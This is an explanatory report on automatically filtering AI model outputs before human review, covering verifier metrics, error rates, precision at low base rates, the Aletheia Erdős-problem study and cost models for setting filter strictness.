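# Automatic Pre-Filtering of AI Model Outputs Before Human Review: Lost Good Outputs, Promoted Bad Ones and the Errors That Remain

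## What does an automatic pre-filter do, and what two mistakes can it make?

Automatic pre-filtering uses a computed score to decide which of an AI model's outputs a person will read. It has spread because language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, now write answers, proofs and software far faster than anyone can check them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released mathematical results from one internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems tried. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A specialist may need weeks to referee a single research paper.

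Most fields use much the same pipeline. A model generates candidates, each a single answer, proof, piece of code or text. A metric gives every candidate a score or a verdict, and a rule, such as "pass everything above 0.7", turns the scores into decisions. A person reviews the candidates that pass, and usually nobody reads the rest. The metric and the rule together make up the filter, so the same metric can give a lenient or a strict filter depending on the threshold.

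In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues used such a filter on an AI agent's responses to 700 open problems because their team could not have evaluated every response; 212 responses passed. *Dual Optimal* (2026) describes a smaller pipeline for a collection of written scenarios. A cheap language model checks each item, the system discards and regenerates those that fail, and four graduate students accept or reject those that pass.

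### The main kinds of metric

The oldest metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, count the words and short word sequences that a candidate shares with a reference text. They take very little compute, but *TAPR* (2026), a paper on rewriting prompts automatically, notes that they often penalise valid paraphrases. Their agreement with human graders varies with the task. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU scores correlated at 0.70 with the grades that human reviewers gave to 45 solutions. However, the reviewers graded against the same reference solutions, so any sensible metric would show some correlation. Traditional metrics did much worse on statistics problems, where *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that none came close to language models in agreement with human scores.

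Software can be checked more directly with unit tests, which run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits how researchers use such tests to judge patches, which are changes that repair a fault in a program. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, because any finite set of tests covers only part of what the program should do. Tests also reject good patches. A test that depends on the exact message or interface in the developer's own repair will fail an equally valid repair that uses a different one. The system that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues note that in one older setup for the PHP language, the patched interpreter was used in judging its own tests.

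Essays, advice and most other free text come with no tests, so developers can train a reward model instead. It learns from human evaluations to give each new output a score that predicts how a person would rate it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judge models trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies.

A large language model (LLM) judge needs no special training. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model prompted with criteria or a rubric to apply to another model's output. It may return a grade or simply accept or reject the output. LLM judges handle paraphrase better than overlap scores do, but they have biases. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by models and found that all but one of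 the judges tested preferred the model's version more as the overlap in wording between the two decreased. Using several judges does not necessarily remove the bias, because judges that share a bias can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, as DeShong and colleagues observe.

Mathematics has the strictest metric, the formal proof checker. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and the computer verifies every step. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. It classes unit tests and LLM judges as imperfect verifiers.

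That certainty extends only to the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report that the FormalConjectures repository held 3,604 formal statements on October 2, 2026, and that its maintainers had by then merged 511 fixes for misformalisation, meaning a formal statement that fails to express the intended one. Browning and colleagues also wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed each in depth, but an AI audit still found that they had made mistakes in 11. For another seven, the published theorem itself was false as printed because it lacked a (mostly trivial) assumption. A faulty statement can cause either mistake. It may be so easy that a worthless proof passes, or it may be false, in which case a good proof of the intended theorem cannot pass.

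A filter can also pass a bad proof when the candidate is written in ordinary language and a model translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot found the right roots without mentioning the error and returned a Lean proof that compiled. Lean correctly confirmed the theorem, but a filter that relied on that result would have passed the faulty written proof.

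Formal checking can also lose good candidates, because a sound proof may take too much work to formalize and so never reach the checker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

### Passing each candidate or keeping the best

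Stroebl and colleagues separate verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own against a criterion, from ranking, which compares candidates and keeps the best. If the filter accepts every candidate that scores above a fixed threshold, the reviewer may receive two candidates one day and 600 the next. A ranking rule that keeps the top 100 makes the workload constant, but it passes 100 candidates even if all of them are bad, and it can drop a good candidate because others scored higher.

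Many pipelines combine the two. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), for example, generates questions for testing search systems. Its LLM judge first discards any question that fails one or more of five logical checks. It then ranks the remaining questions on four aspects of quality, and only the top one is kept.

### Counting the two mistakes

Whatever the metric, each candidate is actually either good or bad, and the filter either passes or discards it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, 50 of them good, and the filter passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

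| | Passed to review | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Bad | 190 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

A "positive" here is a good output that should pass the filter. A false positive is a bad output that the filter promotes, and a false negative is a good output that it discards.

Four rates describe the filter and its material:

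- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that pass, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate (FNR).
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that pass, here 190 of 950, or 20%. The remaining 80% is the true negative rate (TNR).
- The base rate is the share of good candidates before filtering, here 5%.
- Precision is the share of good candidates among those that pass, here 40 of 230, or 17.4%.

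The last figure tends to surprise people. The filter is right about 800 of the 1,000 candidates, and yet more than four out of five that reach the reviewer are bad. The reason is that a fifth of a large group outnumbers four fifths of a small one. In general,

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR),

which in the example is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19). If half of the candidates had been good, the same TPR and FPR would have given a precision of 80%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate behind it. Statisticians often work with the complement of precision: the expected share of bad candidates among those selected is the false discovery rate (FDR).

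Accuracy, the share of all candidates that the filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure when good outputs are rare. A useless filter that rejected everything would be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 950 bad candidates, while the filter in the example is 80% accurate. The problem is easier to miss in less extreme cases. A filter that passes 10 good candidates and 5 bad ones is 95.5% accurate, but it rejects 40 of the 50 good candidates.

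Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to accuracy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They also have doubts about a popular alternative, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a team that must avoid losing good outputs cares only about thresholds with a low FNR. Nie, Ye and colleagues propose setting a maximum FNR and then rejecting as many bad candidates as possible within that limit.

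### When "positive" means bad

Nie and colleagues treat valid solutions as the positive class, but many researchers think of a filter as a fault detector, so a "positive" is a bad item and a "false positive" is a good item wrongly flagged as bad. Under this second convention, true positives swap names with true negatives, and false positives with false negatives.

| What happens | If good is "positive" | If bad is "positive" | Count in *RARE* |
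|---|---|---|---|
| A good item passes | true positive | true negative | 112 |
| The filter discards a good item | false negative | false positive | 51 |
| A bad item passes | false positive | false negative | 8 |
| The filter discards a bad item | true negative | true positive | 69 |

The counts in the last column come from Cho and Lee, who asked eight researchers to check their LLM judge's decisions and treated "Fail" as the positive class. For the stage that filters pieces of information, they report a precision of 57.5% (69 of the 120 discarded items were truly bad) and a recall, the share of bad items that were discarded, of 89.6%. If good items are the positives instead, the same decisions give a precision of 93.3% (112 of the 120 items kept), a TPR of 68.7% (112 of 163) and an FPR of 10.4% (8 of 77).

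Some measures can be converted without the counts. Recall for bad items equals the filter's TNR, so subtracting it from 100% gives the filter's FPR. A fault detector's false positive rate is the filter's FNR. Precision is harder to convert because one version describes the discarded items and the other describes the passed ones. Converting between them requires the four counts, or at least the base rate.

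The TPR and FPR also depend on how Cho and Lee drew their sample, which had equal numbers of passed and failed items, 120 of each at this stage. The sample gives fair estimates of the share of good items among all passed items (93.3%) and all discards (42.5%), but its TPR and FPR do not carry over to the full pool. If the judge had failed only one item in ten, the same findings would imply a TPR of about 95% and an FPR of about 51%.

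*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tested a filter that removed suspect candidates before a majority vote among eight. On one set of problems, the filtered vote scored 29.8 and the plain vote 43.6, a gap the paper attributes to "a 54.9%-false-positive filter". The false positives here are correct candidates that the filter deleted, so the remedy would be to loosen it. A careless reader could take the phrase to mean that the filter let too many bad candidates through, and wrongly conclude that it should be stricter.

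### Why one mistake is easier to see

A false positive goes to a human reviewer, who may recognise it after spending some time reading it, or may accept it, in which case it becomes an escaped error. A false negative is discarded before review, so nobody has the chance to catch it. In the running example, the 10 lost candidates are among 770 discards, or one in 77, and someone who read 50 of those discards at random would have about an even chance of finding none.

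Reviewers complain about the bad candidates they have to read but never see the good ones the filter discarded, which probably biases people toward raising the filter's threshold. Losing a good candidate matters less if the model can produce another. Stroebl and colleagues regard false negatives as the lesser problem when one can keep generating candidates until a good one passes. Nie and colleagues consider research problems where valid solutions are rare and discarding one may mean losing a discovery.

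Finding false negatives requires checking what the filter rejected. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, did this with research papers instead of model outputs. A language model screened 2,245 records by title and abstract. Human screening of every record it retained would expose the false positives but not the wrong exclusions, so two authors also judged a sample of 207 excluded records without seeing the model's labels. One of the 207 belonged in the review.

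## How much reviewing does a filter save when good outputs are rare?

A reviewer with limited time mostly wants to know how many candidates they must read to find each good one. Without a filter, the average is 1/p, where p is the base rate. In the running example, 5% of candidates are good, so the reviewer reads an average of 20 for each good one.

With a filter, the average is the reciprocal of precision. Inverting the formula for precision from the previous section gives

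reviews per good candidate retained = 1 + (1 − p)·FPR / (p·TPR).

The 1 stands for reading the good candidate itself, and the fraction is the number of bad candidates that pass the filter for each good one. Nie and colleagues use the same formula to measure human effort. In the running example, it gives 1 + (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.8), or 5.75 reviews per good candidate. The reviewer reads 230 candidates to find 40 good ones, which would take about 800 reviews without the filter.

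The next table applies the same filter at three base rates, and then improves it in two ways.

| Base rate | No filter | TPR 80%, FPR 20% | TPR raised to 100% | FPR halved to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 50.75 | 40.8 | 25.9 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.75 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

When half of the candidates are good, the filter saves little reviewing, because without it the reviewer would read only about two candidates to find each good one. When only 0.5% are good, the filter saves about 149 reviews for each good candidate found, but the reviewer still has to read about 51.

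The FPR matters most when p is small because there are so many bad candidates that could pass. At a base rate of 0.5%, they outnumber the good ones by 199 to 1, so nearly all the candidates this filter passes are bad. Raising the TPR from 80% to 100% would only divide the number of bad candidates read per good one by 1.25. Lowering the FPR from 20% to 1% would reduce the reviewer's reading to 3.5 candidates per good one. For at least half of the passed candidates to be good, the FPR would have to be about 0.4% or lower.

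However rare good candidates become, a filter also cannot cut the reviews per good candidate by more than a factor of TPR/FPR, which is four here. The actual reduction is by a factor of 1.6 at a base rate of 50%, 3.5 at 5% and 3.9 at 0.5%. Lowering the FPR raises the limit, which is why so much work on LLM judges aims to catch more bad candidates without rejecting more good ones.

The formula doesn't count the good candidates that the filter discards. The filter from the previous section that passed only 10 good candidates and 5 bad ones lost most of the good ones, yet reviewers would need only 1.5 reviews per good candidate. Nie and colleagues guard against such losses by limiting the FNR. The formula also assumes that every review takes the same amount of time, which a study of real mathematical problems shows can be far from true.

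### 700 responses to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each as open or solved. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia, which has its own verifier for checking proofs written in ordinary language, returned 212 responses as potentially correct.

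A team of mathematicians then went through the 212. Most were not experts in the relevant areas, so they first made a quick pass that left 27 candidates, accepting that their judgments might be noisier as a result. A smaller group of specialists examined the 27 carefully and asked outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new. The quick human pass was a second filter, leaving the specialists with about two candidates for each one finally counted as a success.

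The team reached a definite verdict on 200 responses, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. They marked the other 12 responses as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Only 13 of the 63 technically correct responses were "meaningfully correct", which meant that they addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Nine of those 13 turned out to have solutions already in the literature. Aletheia's solutions to the other four appeared to be new, although two covered only part of a problem.

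The reviewing cost depends heavily on which of these groups one calls good:

| What counts as good | Responses | Share of the 200 | Reviews per good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 3.2 |
| Also answers the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% | 15.4 |
| Also appears to be new, at least in part | 4 | 2% | 50 |

A better check for correctness would have reduced the reviewing, but by a limited amount. Even a perfect check, which passed all 63 correct responses and none of the 137 flawed ones, would have left nearly five reviews per meaningfully correct response and about 16 per new one.

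The verdicts were also less certain than the counts suggest. Five mathematicians graded the original response to Erdős-1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain infinite series is always irrational. The model had justified one step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four graders thought this was standard enough and accepted the response, while the fifth found it not rigorous enough and marked the response incorrect. Internal debate did not settle the matter, and the team eventually used Aletheia's output from a different run. Anyone measuring a filter's TPR and FPR against human grades will meet cases like this, where the verdict depends on the grader.

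### Correct answers to the wrong problem, and to solved ones

The 50 responses that were only technically correct interpreted the problem in a way that missed its intent and often made it trivial. Most of these errors came from ambiguous notation and definitions. Aletheia had not been given the conventions used on Bloom's site, and it confused different valid meanings of terms such as "convolution" and "completeness". In other cases, the site or Erdős's own paper had left something out.

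Erdős-75, a problem about infinite graphs, is the most awkward example. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated, which was non-trivial, and the website had copied the statement accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But that paper omitted a condition on the size of the graph that appears in two of his other papers. The team learned this only from outside experts. Neither a verifier that compared the proof with the given statement nor a careful human who knew only that statement would have had reason to reject the proof.

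Novelty was just as hard to establish. "Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. For five of the 13 successes, Aletheia itself found an existing solution in the literature. For another four, it produced a solution that human checkers later found elsewhere. One of these, Erdős-1089, had been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were solving an Erdős problem. Another, Erdős-397, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

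The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs to see whether it had copied the known solutions directly, and found no sign that it had. They could not rule out that it had absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Feng and colleagues describe the last stage, in which they searched the literature and asked whether each solution addressed the intended problem, as the longest and most arduous of the project. Their count of new solutions fell from a high of nine to four during this stage and after they circulated the results, and none of the reductions came from an error in a proof. The time per response is therefore very uneven, because a reviewer can abandon a flawed proof at its first serious mistake but still has to search the literature after finding a correct one.

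A separate episode from the same month shows how easily a solved problem can be mistaken for an open one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who co-authored the Aletheia study, posted an AI solution to Erdős-333 on Christmas morning, believing it to be the first of its kind. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Aletheia had already found that the problem was solved, so in this case the AI's literature search worked better than the human one.

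### The 488 rejected responses

Feng and colleagues report human grades only for the 212 responses that the verifier passed, of which 200 received definite verdicts and 12 were ambiguous. Without grades for the other 488, nobody can calculate the verifier's TPR from their figures.

The verifier's FPR was at least 22%. That is the rate if every rejected response was wrong, in which case the verifier passed 137 of 625 incorrect responses. If some of the rejected responses were correct, there were fewer incorrect ones in total and the FPR was higher.

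The saving is less certain. The verifier passed 30% of the responses, so if it discarded no meaningfully correct ones, it reduced the reviews per meaningfully correct response by a factor of 3.3, the maximum possible. If it discarded 13 meaningfully correct responses, the factor was about 1.7. If it discarded 30, the mathematicians would have done equally well by drawing 212 responses at random. A verifier no better than chance seems unlikely, but the published counts do not rule it out. Grading a random sample of the rejected responses would have narrowed the range considerably.

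Later successes on the same list also do not show whether Aletheia's verifier rejected good solutions. By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Liam Price had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős-728, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as open but minor. The problem was presumably among Aletheia's 700, but it is not among the 13 successes. Aletheia may have failed to solve it, or its verifier may have rejected a good solution.

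### How the base rate has moved since December 2025

These figures describe models from December 2025, and AI has since solved much harder problems. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. Three of the ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1 also solved Erdős problems. Bloom's site listed 483 of 1,179 problems as solved when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper. By October 17, the figure was 576 of 1,221, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. But people found some of those solutions, and others were already in the literature.

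OpenAI's October release covered far more than Erdős problems, and its 372 groups of results represent about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems that the model attempted. In the Aletheia study, the 13 meaningfully correct responses were just under 2% of 700. The two lists contain different problems and the two teams counted different things, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress. For a filter with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, raising the base rate from 2% to 9% would cut the reviews per good candidate from about 13 to 3.5.

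The base rate of good outputs falls again on harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved before were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, but counts the unit distance conjecture and two others as famous problems whose solution was a watershed. Good outputs will probably stay rare where people most want them, as long as researchers keep giving models problems at the edge of their abilities.

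### What remains when checking proofs is free

A proof checker such as Lean removes most of the reviewing work in the formula, because its FPR for correctness is practically zero. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that an accepted proof may still answer the wrong problem or repeat a known result.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, make the stronger claim that only the question of whether each step of the proof follows can ever be left to a machine. They argue that a person must judge whether the formal statement means what the original question meant, and whether the result matters. To check by computer that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would first have to write the question in formal terms, and a person would then have to judge whether that version was faithful.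 Checking that version by computer would raise the same problem, so a person would still have to decide what the words mean.

They also measured how much reading this leaves, using OpenAI's ten results from August. The Lean proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a person needs to check came to only 55.6 kilobytes, about 379 times less. But the statements contain 218 definitions written specially for them, and a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. An author could sometimes have used definitions from Lean's shared library instead, which many people have already examined. For one of the results, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, the statement is only 223 lines long, but checking it takes a specialist in a narrow field who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI's records list AI agents as the reviewers of the whole collection.

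Kallel and El Louadi conclude that when results are easy to generate and Lean can check their proofs automatically, expert judgment becomes the bottleneck. If experts in a field have *H* hours to spare and each statement takes *a* hours to check, they can judge only *H/a* results, however many proofs Lean accepts. They point to the Connes result, which people were still arguing about four weeks after its release. By contrast, five mathematicians published a human-checked version of the unit distance proof on the day OpenAI announced it.

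Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the reviewing burden varies between results. One of the August statements needed 60 special definitions and another only three. The most striking result in OpenAI's October release concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. That leaves little room for a mismatch. The paper also reports that 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

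The argument about meaning shows only that no program can settle whether a statement is faithful. A program can still find many unfaithful statements, as the AI audit of Browning and colleagues' handwritten statements did. An automatic check for misread problems would be another imperfect filter, with its own TPR and FPR, but it could have spared Feng and colleagues some of their 50 vacuous answers.

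Results can be ambiguous even when the problems are stated formally. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems by proving formal statements in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine and found seven distinct problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the others depended on which of three meanings of "density" Erdős had in mind.

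In their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom do this work before any model starts. Bloom chose the problems for their mathematical interest, picked the version that best captured the spirit of each, and personally reviewed the 18 statements that a program had translated into Lean. The checker then accepts only a proof or disproof of exactly the approved statement, so an expert needs to read each problem only once, however many attempts models make. That reading does not establish whether a solution is novel. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small tweak of existing methods, and that experts may need a lot of time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

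## When does a promoted bad output cost more than a lost good one?

The number of reviews per good candidate accounts only for the reading time wasted on bad ones. But some bad candidates get past the reviewer, and an accepted error in a medical answer or a published proof can do far more harm than the wasted time. A discarded good candidate may be anything from nearly worthless to a major discovery. Deciding how strict a filter should be requires weighing wasted time, the harm from accepted errors and the value of lost good candidates on the same scale.

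### Pricing the two mistakes

A simple model needs five quantities:

- *r* is the cost of reviewing one candidate.
- *B* is the benefit of a good candidate that the reviewer accepts.
- *H* is the harm from an escaped error, a bad candidate that the reviewer accepts.
- *m* is the reviewer miss rate, the share of bad candidates reaching the reviewer that the reviewer accepts.
- *a* is the share of good candidates that the reviewer accepts. It is usually below 100%, because reviewers reject some good work too.

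Suppose a candidate has probability *q* of being good. Discarding it costs no reviewing time and brings no benefit, so its value is zero. Passing it costs *r* whatever happens. If the candidate is good, it brings an average benefit of *aB*, and if it is bad, it does an average harm of *mH*. The expected value of passing it is therefore

*qaB* − (1 − *q*)*mH* − *r*.

This is above zero, and the candidate is worth passing, when

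*q* > (*r* + *mH*) / (*aB* + *mH*).

Suppose the review cost is 2, the benefit of accepting a good candidate is 100, the harm of accepting a bad one is 500, and the reviewer accepts 95% of good candidates. If the reviewer also accepts 10% of bad ones, a candidate is worth reviewing only when its chance of being good is above 52/145, or 36%. If the reviewer catches every bad one, that threshold falls to 2/95, or about 2%. The filter should therefore pass a candidate with a 10% chance of being good to the second reviewer but not to the first.

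A less reliable reviewer therefore needs a stricter filter. With these costs, human review justifies a lenient filter only if the reviewer catches nearly every bad output.

The same numbers give the expected loss from each mistake. For a promoted bad candidate, it is *r* + *mH*, the reviewer's time plus the expected harm. For a lost good one, it is *aB* − *r*, the expected benefit minus the reviewing time saved. With a miss rate of 10%, these are 52 and 93, so losing a good candidate is worse. Promoting a bad one becomes worse once the reviewer misses more than about 18% of bad candidates.

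However, the filter may make the less serious mistake far more often. In the running example, it promotes 40 good candidates and 190 bad ones. The good ones gain 40 × 93, or 3,720, and the bad ones lose 190 × 52, or 9,880, for a net loss of 6,160, or about 27 per review. Precision is 17.4%, less than half of the 36% needed to break even, so the team would do better to review nothing. To break even, it would have to cut the filter's FPR from 20% to about 7.5% while keeping the same TPR, or find a reviewer who misses no more than 3.5% of bad candidates.

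That loss is an average over all 230 candidates. If the metric gives scores and not just verdicts, some of the 230 may have more than a 36% chance of being good, and those are still worth reading. Picking them out requires knowing what chance each score corresponds to, since a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance.

The next table shows how the threshold depends on the reviewer and on the harm, with the other quantities unchanged.

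| Reviewer miss rate | Harm of 50 | Harm of 500 | Harm of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 7% | 36% | 84% |
| 20% | 11% | 52% | 92% |

The miss rate and the harm affect the rule only through their product, so a reviewer who misses 1% of errors with a harm of 5,000 each needs the same filter as one who misses 10% of errors with a harm of 500 each. More careful reviewing can also replace a stricter filter. If doubling the time per review cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5%, the threshold falls from 36% to 24%.

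All of these quantities can vary for the same task. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on the use of AI in research, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out that the length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A short answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, and an expert may need only minutes to check a claim that would take a novice days.

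The miss rate depends on the filter as well as on the reviewer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns of plausible but incorrect AI arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. A filter that removes the obvious errors leaves the reviewer with the plausible ones, so a miss rate measured on a random sample of bad candidates will probably underestimate the rate for those that pass the filter. Tightening the filter could raise the miss rate, which would cancel part of the gain.

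### When a lost output is easy to replace

The model counts the full benefit of a good candidate as lost whenever the filter discards one. This overstates the loss if another candidate would do just as well, because the loss is then only the effort of finding a replacement, which may be small.

In *RARE*, the test for search systems, a promoted bad question does more harm than a lost good one. A model writes several paraphrased questions from each set of facts, all requiring the same evidence, and only one survives the final ranking. Discarding a sound question therefore loses very little as long as another paraphrase passes. But a flawed question that gets through can distort the score of every search system that developers test on it. Cho and Lee say they would rather exclude valid content than keep logically flawed questions.

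A human check covered the second filtering stage, which judges whole questions after the first stage has filtered pieces of information. It found that 12 of the 120 passed questions were bad and 59 of the 120 discarded questions were good. The judge was therefore discarding almost as many good questions as bad ones.

Across both stages, 20 bad items passed in Cho and Lee's sample, or 8.3% of all passed items. Cho and Lee report the share as only 4.2% because they divided by all 480 items in the sample, half of which were discards.

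Whether the second stage is justified depends on how much harm a flawed question does compared with the good a sound one does. No human reviews the questions between the filter and the finished test, so *m* and *a* are both 100%, *r* is zero, and the threshold becomes *H*/(*B* + *H*). About 90% of the passed questions were good, so keeping them is worthwhile unless a flawed question does more than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. About 49% of the discarded questions were good, so discarding them is worthwhile if a flawed question does at least roughly as much harm as a sound one does good. That is a modest requirement, and the paraphrases lower it further. The case for discarding would be weaker if the judge tended to reject one kind of question, such as the hardest, because easier replacements would make the test easier.

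Strictness can also start earlier, in the instructions to the model that produces the candidates. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. They told the first model that a claimed proof or counterexample with a gap was "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". If a model left a conjecture unresolved, the next model received its notes and tried again, up to a total of three attempts.

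The models proposed 125 resolutions: 82 on the first attempt, 26 on the second and 17 on the third. More than a third therefore came after an earlier model had declined to claim success. Seven of the 11 proofs from the third attempt built on work from the earlier attempts. Holding back an incomplete argument was cheap because the median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71. But the later attempts used stronger models, and another try with the same model might not have done as well.

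It is less clear whether the instruction kept bad proofs out. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each proposal and accepted 84% of them. No expert checked them, however, and Jenne and colleagues caution that the two copies may make the same mathematical errors.

Replacing a lost good candidate can also be expensive even when generation costs little, because somebody has to recognise the replacement. In the running example, the filter promotes 4.75 bad candidates for each good one. With a miss rate of 10%, finding one more good candidate costs about 247 in reviewing and harm, excluding generation, while the lost one was worth 93. Discarding freely is easiest to justify when the filter is already precise.

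### Harm that grows after acceptance

The other argument for strictness is that a bad output can keep doing damage after a reviewer accepts it. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea creates this debt only once researchers stop treating it as provisional and use it to design an experiment or support another claim. Every further step makes an undiscovered error more damaging and harder to trace.

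The damage depends on how the claims are connected. A correction is fairly easy to follow when each claim rests on the one before, but revising an assumption that many claims share may reopen several of them at once. Celik and Al-Hashimi are especially wary of claims that support one another in a circle, because this can look like independent confirmation.

One paper proposes "decision gates", points at which researchers must either check the claims that the next stage depends on or have a named person accept the remaining risk. The paper does not test the scheme, but it fits the cost model well, because the harm from a wrong idea is small during early exploration and rises when a team commits money or publishes. A single threshold for the whole project would be too strict at the start or too lenient at the end.

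### When nothing can replace the lost output

But on open research problems, where Nie and colleagues worry about losing a discovery, generating more candidates may not replace a lost good output. If a filter rejects a proof because the method is unfamiliar, it will probably reject the next proof that uses the same method.

Their remedy, a maximum FNR, follows a principle that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Its advantage is that nobody has to say what an unknown discovery would be worth. Still, any limit implies a value, and the experiments by Nie and colleagues can be used to estimate one.

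For one of their baselines, they asked gpt-5-mini for 16 verdicts on each of a set of solutions to university competition problems, and rejected a solution if enough of the verdicts were negative. This method rejected 28.5% of the invalid solutions when the threshold was set to keep every valid one, and 75.4% when the threshold was allowed to reject up to 10% of the valid ones.

With 1,000 candidates, 50 of them good, the stricter limit on losses would save at most five good candidates and send the reviewer about 446 more bad ones, or at least 89 for each good one saved. Even with a perfect reviewer, the additional reading would cost about 180 per good candidate saved, almost twice the 93 that each is worth in the example. If the reviewer misses 10% of the bad candidates, the cost rises to about 4,600, and a good candidate would have to bring a benefit of nearly 4,900 instead of 100 to justify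 it. The proof of a famous conjecture might well be worth that much more than a routine result, but a paraphrased test question would not be.

A strict filter can also lose a valuable output over a repairable fault. Nie and colleagues ran their own checking system on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. The system found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after correction. A filter that rejected every paper with a genuine mistake would have discarded all 11. For outputs like these, "good" has to include "worth repairing", and the effort of repair should count as part of the review effort.

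Security teams have a different reason for leniency. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes using a language model to filter alerts about passwords and access keys accidentally left in code. The candidates are suspicious pieces of text rather than AI outputs, and the good ones are real credentials. If the filter suppresses the alert for a real credential, that credential stays exposed, even if the filter lets through alerts about others. A false alarm mostly wastes some of a developer's time.

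In the model, *H* is close to zero and the threshold is about *r*/(*aB*). If preventing a break-in is worth 10,000 and a review costs 2, an alert is worth reviewing even if it has only a 0.02% chance of being real. The break-in may also hurt customers who could not have seen the alert, which is another reason to keep the threshold low.

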